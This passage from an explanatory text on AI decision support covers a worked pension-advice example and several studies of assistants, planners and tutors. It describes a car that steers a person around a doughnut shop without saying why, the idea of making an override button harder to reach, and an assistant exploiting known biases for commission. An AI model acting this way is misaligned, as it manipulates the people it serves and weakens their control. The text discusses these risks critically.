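One objection is that people may not know how they decide. Someone who says they chose a patient for the sake of her children may have reacted to something else and found a respectable reason afterwards. The interviews give this worry some support. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many said the closest match to their own was to give each feature a weight and add the weights. But they could not give precise weights, and their explanations of particular choices often involved thresholds or a single decisive feature. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect considerations that participants did not mention.

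Researchers can treat a reported rule as a hypothesis and test it on further choices. If someone says that it matters whether a patient has dependants, but not how many, researchers can offer pairs of otherwise identical patients, one with one dependant and the other with two. A person who follows the rule should have no consistent preference between them. Three choices per person were too few for such a test.

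Cousins and colleagues tested whether a model could detect these rules if people did use them. For one simulated decider, the two-stage model predicted 76% of choices and revealed the thresholds for dependants and waiting time. Logistic regression was nearly as accurate, at 74%, but revealed neither threshold. This is again a recovery test, so it does not establish that real people follow the rules they describe.

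An inaccurate account of a past choice can still be useful. Keswani and colleagues found that participants often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. This makes their answers weaker evidence of whether a model reproduces how they decided, but a hospital designing an allocation policy may care more about the recommendation. Some participants suspected that they were biased, for example because being parents made them favour patients with dependants, and they hoped an AI system would be more objective. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would also reproduce any such bias.

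## Decision support that asks the person

When someone changes their mind while explaining a choice, as some people did in the kidney interviews, an adviser can ask why. The adviser can also show them what the model has inferred and ask whether it is right. The reply is new evidence, and it sometimes shows that the model corrected the wrong answer.

### A pension choice, step by step

Suppose Grace is about to retire. A guaranteed plan would pay her $20,000 a year for life. A fund would pay either $30,000 or $14,000 a year, with equal chances. An adviser, either a person or a program, takes her through five steps.

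1. Elicit choices. The adviser first describes the fund as paying either $10,000 more than the guaranteed plan or $6,000 less, and Grace picks the guaranteed plan. Later, the adviser describes both plans as a basic $14,000 plus an extra. The extra is $6,000 with the guaranteed plan, and either $16,000 or nothing with the fund. This time she picks the fund.
2. Infer utility and bias. Loss aversion explains both answers. If a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain, the fund's possible $6,000 loss outweighs its possible $10,000 gain. In the other description there are no losses, and the fund's average extra of $8,000 beats $6,000.
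3. Show the inconsistency and propose a correction. The adviser puts the two descriptions side by side, points out that the incomes are identical, and suggests the fund, which pays $2,000 a year more on average.
4. Let the person respond. Grace rejects the correction. Her rent and bills come to $18,000, and on $14,000 she would have to move. She says that her mistake was choosing the fund, because she was thinking about the extras and did not add up the totals.
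5. Update. The adviser adds a new explanation, in which Grace's utility falls sharply below $18,000, and looks for a way to test it.

The adviser was right that the wording had affected Grace, but had corrected the wrong answer. Her neighbour, who owns his house outright, might give the same two answers, look at the totals and happily switch to the fund. The adviser could not tell from their choices alone that he and Grace need different advice.

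Grace may also have come up with her reason after deciding, so the adviser should test it. If she can split her savings, putting a third into the fund would leave her with either $23,333 or $18,000. Someone who cares mainly about the rent should accept this, since it always covers the bills and averages $20,667. Someone with a loss aversion of 2.25 should refuse, because the possible loss of $2,000 outweighs the possible gain of $3,333. Suppose the adviser first thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and each predicts her answers correctly 90% of the time. If she accepts the split, the probability of the rent explanation rises to 90%.

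### Measuring, advising and teaching

Grace's adviser does three jobs that are easy to confuse. Measuring her preferences means finding out what she wants without changing it, so the adviser should ask both questions before recommending anything. Advising her means helping her with this decision, and a good recommendation may well change her mind. Teaching her means improving how she decides without the adviser, for example by getting her to add up total incomes before comparing plans.

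A system can do one of these jobs well and another badly. If Grace follows every recommendation, she may end up with a suitable pension but learn nothing, and her later choices will reveal little about her own preferences.

A designer also has to decide whether to measure preferences by what people say or by what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two in an online experiment on risk. Participants write instructions for an AI agent and also answer questions about pairs of lotteries, and the researchers compare how well the agent learns from each. An adviser could collect both from Grace and ask her about any conflict between them.

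### Assistants that learn from rejected advice

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) presents an assistant that makes suggestions ("have you considered doing this?") and leaves the decision to the user. It starts without knowing the user's goals or biases and infers both from how the user responds.

Their model of the user has two stages. The user first picks the best action they can think of, following the noisy-rationality rule. They then switch to the assistant's suggestion with probability

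logistic(β × (value of the suggestion − value of the user's own choice))

Both values come from the user's own understanding of the problem, which may be wrong. A biased user can therefore reject good advice, and the rejection is evidence about the bias.

One of their two tests involved planning a day trip around 100 sights. About half the simulated users had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant suggests a distant museum that is worth 2 more than the user's own choice, and β is 1. An unbiased user would refuse it about 12% of the time, and an anchored user would always refuse it. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, one refusal raises the probability of anchoring to 89%. In practice, the user may also refuse because they dislike museums, and a suggestion closer to the route would help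 the assistant tell the two explanations apart.

In simulations of 75 trips, De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with several programs that first learned the user's goals and then did some or all of the planning themselves. From the 18th interaction onwards, users with the advisory assistant had better trips than users with any of these programs. After 11 interactions, the assistant, which inferred each user's bias, also did better than versions that assumed every user was anchored or that none were.

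In the other test, simulated users decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. They were biased towards either optimism or pessimism about demand. For example, if demand averages 4 units with a standard deviation of 2, an optimist might plan as if it were certain to be 6. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs, with later rewards counting for less.

| Who makes the decisions | Total reward |
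|---|---|
| The user, without help | 123.7 |
| A program that returns control to the user when it is unsure | 163.1 |
| A program that watches the user, infers goals and bias, then takes over | 165.6 |
| The user with advice, plus an assistant that can also act directly | 175.0 |
| The user with advice only | 185.5 |
| A program that already knows the user's true goals | 187.6 |

Advice alone did nearly as well as a program with perfect knowledge of the goals. De Peuter and Kaski think much of the advantage in the day-trip test came from users ignoring bad suggestions, whereas a program that acts directly carries out its mistakes. People may also value control for its own sake. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, point out that highly autonomous household robots can make their users feel less in control.

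The simulated users followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a real person. The protection against bad advice also disappears if a user's bias makes them accept the advice.

### A planner that needs permission

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, gave the machine more initiative. A "centaur" is a human and an AI system that act together as one decision-maker. At each step the machine proposes an action, and the human either allows it or overrides it. In the model, overriding takes effort, so the human does it only if their own preferred action seems better than the machine's by enough to outweigh that effort.

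The researchers used a version of the lunch problem in which a self-driving car takes the person to a vegan restaurant. The person discounts later rewards hyperbolically, so they may stop the car for a doughnut on the way. The machine has to use what the person allows to infer how steeply they discount and how much effort an override takes.

In the earlier example, the direct route to the cafe is initially worth 1.8 to Alice and the detour 1.5, so she objects to the detour only if overriding costs less than 0.3. On the direct route, the donut is eventually worth 5 to her and the cafe 4.5, so she stops for the donut if overriding costs less than 0.5. If the cost is between 0.3 and 0.5, she would stop on the direct route but will put up with the detour, so the car can get her to the cafe by avoiding the donut store.

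The simulations produced the same three outcomes. When the penalty for overriding was close to zero, a steeply discounting person always took control and went for the doughnut. When the penalty was high, the car could drive straight past the shop. At intermediate penalties, the planner tried the direct route, the person overrode it, and in later episodes the planner took the detour, which the person allowed.

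In another simulation, the person greatly overestimated the chance that certain moves would fail. The planner inferred the person's mistaken beliefs within about 10 of 100 steps, and the pair then did better than the person alone. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the accurate beliefs to the person and the mistaken ones to the machine, the machine learned to act better from the overrides.

These experiments used only simulated humans. Even if real people behaved the same way, allowing an action would be a weak form of agreement. Alice accepts the detour because objecting isn't worth the trouble, and nobody has told her its purpose. A designer could get more acceptances by making the override button harder to reach. If Alice has asked for help eating healthily, the car is serving a goal she chose, but it could still explain the detour and ask whether she wants it.

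However, explanations can take a long time. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects rock samples with a person who wrongly believes that its sensors are poor. The rover could measure each rock from a distance until the evidence convinces the person, but this might take longer than driving to every rock.

### A tutor for planning

A tutor is meant to improve how people decide, so that they need less advice later. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built one and tested it on people.

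Participants moved a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps, collecting a gain or loss at each. The amounts were hidden, but participants could pay $1 to reveal the one at any location by clicking on it. They could win or lose up to $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. The clicks made part of each person's planning visible to the program.

The researchers calculated the best strategy by weighing the value of each piece of information against its cost. In this task, the best strategy is to look at the final locations first and, if one shows a gain of $48, to go straight there without checking the steps in between. After a poor click, the tutor made the participant wait and highlighted a better one. Some of the other participants received feedback only on their moves, and the rest practised without feedback.

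The table shows average scores on later tests without feedback. A score of 0 means choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy or a close approximation to it. Each row comes from a separate experiment.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning task | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Flight-planning task a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
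| Web where every step matters equally | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Road trip with hotel prices to look up | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The tutor worked mainly by teaching people to start planning from the end. On the original task, 98% of tutored participants' plans began with a final location, compared with 66% after practice alone. The benefit lasted at least a day and carried over to a longer task of the same kind.

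It carried over much less to the road trip, which looked quite different. Tutored participants did better there than those who had only practised, but not significantly better than those who had received feedback on their moves. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside an experiment, where people have no cue that two tasks are related. In a follow-up, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. The researchers think such tutors should not be deployed until people can learn when a strategy applies.

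The tutor did not have to infer anyone's preferences, because the task set the goal. A pension tutor could avoid much of the problem by teaching Grace to work out her total income under each plan, which helps whether she cares most about average income or about covering the rent. If it taught her to choose the plan with the highest average, it would be teaching her a preference as well as a method.

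### Instructions and intentions

Suppose Grace tells a program that manages her savings to "keep everything in the guaranteed plan". She intends to cover her rent, and the split would do that with a higher average income. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between an AI system that does what someone instructs, one that does what they intend, and one that does what is good for them. Taking instructions too literally can be disastrous, but intentions can also be faulty. Grace may intend to cover only her rent because she has forgotten about her heating bills.

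In *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), Horter and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words rather than obey them literally. This supports a program that recognises what Grace meant by "guaranteed", but not one that understands her intention and then overrides it because a bias model classifies it as loss aversion.

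*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. It also examines how this advantage shrinks when the robot misjudges what the person cares about or how rational they are. Grace's adviser made that kind of error when its first model left out the rent. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

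An adviser who can talk to Grace can also ask whether she would accept a split that always covers her rent. Answering would take her a minute, while a wrong guess could cost her thousands of dollars a year. For small decisions, guessing is better, since few people want to discuss every instruction they give to a vacuum cleaner.

### Whether the person's review is a reliable check

A wrong bias model can still do harm when the person has the final say, because the person's reply is also behaviour, and the adviser can influence it.

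People sometimes accept advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which people answered memory questions and puzzles, received a robot's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The robot was more persuasive when the researchers presented it as a peer than as an authority. Georgia Tech reports a graduate's finding that people liked AI agents more when they seemed human but were more likely to follow ones that sounded robotic. A designer could therefore change how often people accept a correction by changing the adviser's manner.

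Grace's acceptance of the split is weaker evidence if she tends to defer to the adviser. Suppose that half the time she takes whatever the adviser suggests, and the other half she answers as before. She would then accept 95% of the time if the rent explanation is right and 55% of the time if loss aversion is. Her acceptance would raise the probability of the rent explanation from 50% to only 63%, rather than to 90%.

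One remedy is to ask Grace for her answer before showing a recommendation, as the researchers did in the robot experiment. The difference between that answer and the one she gives afterwards measures the adviser's influence. An adviser could also use practice questions to estimate how deferential she is, and include her deference in the model as another bias. De Peuter and Kaski make a similar suggestion for users whose biases lead them to follow bad advice.

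How an adviser presents a conflict also affects how people resolve it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people were as willing to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to fit its opposite. Grace's adviser called the fund "the correction", which implied that her choice of the guaranteed plan was the error. A fairer display would show both answers, the total incomes and the case for changing either answer. The adviser could also vary the order of the answers and ask again on another day. If Grace's decision depends on which answer appears first, the adviser should record the conflict as unresolved.

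Influence can also build up over time. Suppose Grace reviews her pension every year, and the adviser counts each acceptance as independent evidence with odds of nine to one. After three acceptances, it will assign its explanation a probability of 99.9%. If it allowed for deference at the rate above, the probability would be 84%. If Grace now accepts purely out of habit, further acceptances add no evidence, and an adviser that still counts them is treating the effects of its own advice as evidence that the advice was right.

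Callaway and colleagues' follow-up shows how this could happen with real people. Participants kept looking at the final locations first because the tutor had taught them to, even where doing so had no special benefit. An observer unaware of the training might conclude that they cared unusually strongly about distant rewards.

To guard against this, the adviser can record what Grace chose before it gave any advice, and mark which later choices followed a recommendation. It can also show her its conclusions in plain words, such as "you want at least $18,000 a year", so that she can correct them. Neither step makes the starting point completely neutral, because even the opening question has to describe the fund in some particular way. The adviser could also be deliberately misused. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken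 that person's control. An operator who earns a commission on the fund would have a reason to allow this. Rewarding the adviser for the number of corrections people accept would create the same incentive.

Refusals are less vulnerable to these problems. If Grace defers half the time, she would refuse the split 5% of the time under the rent explanation and 45% of the time under loss aversion. The odds are still nine to one, because deferring to a recommendation can lead her to accept but never to refuse. An adviser who suspects that people are deferring should therefore give more weight to a "no" than to a "yes".
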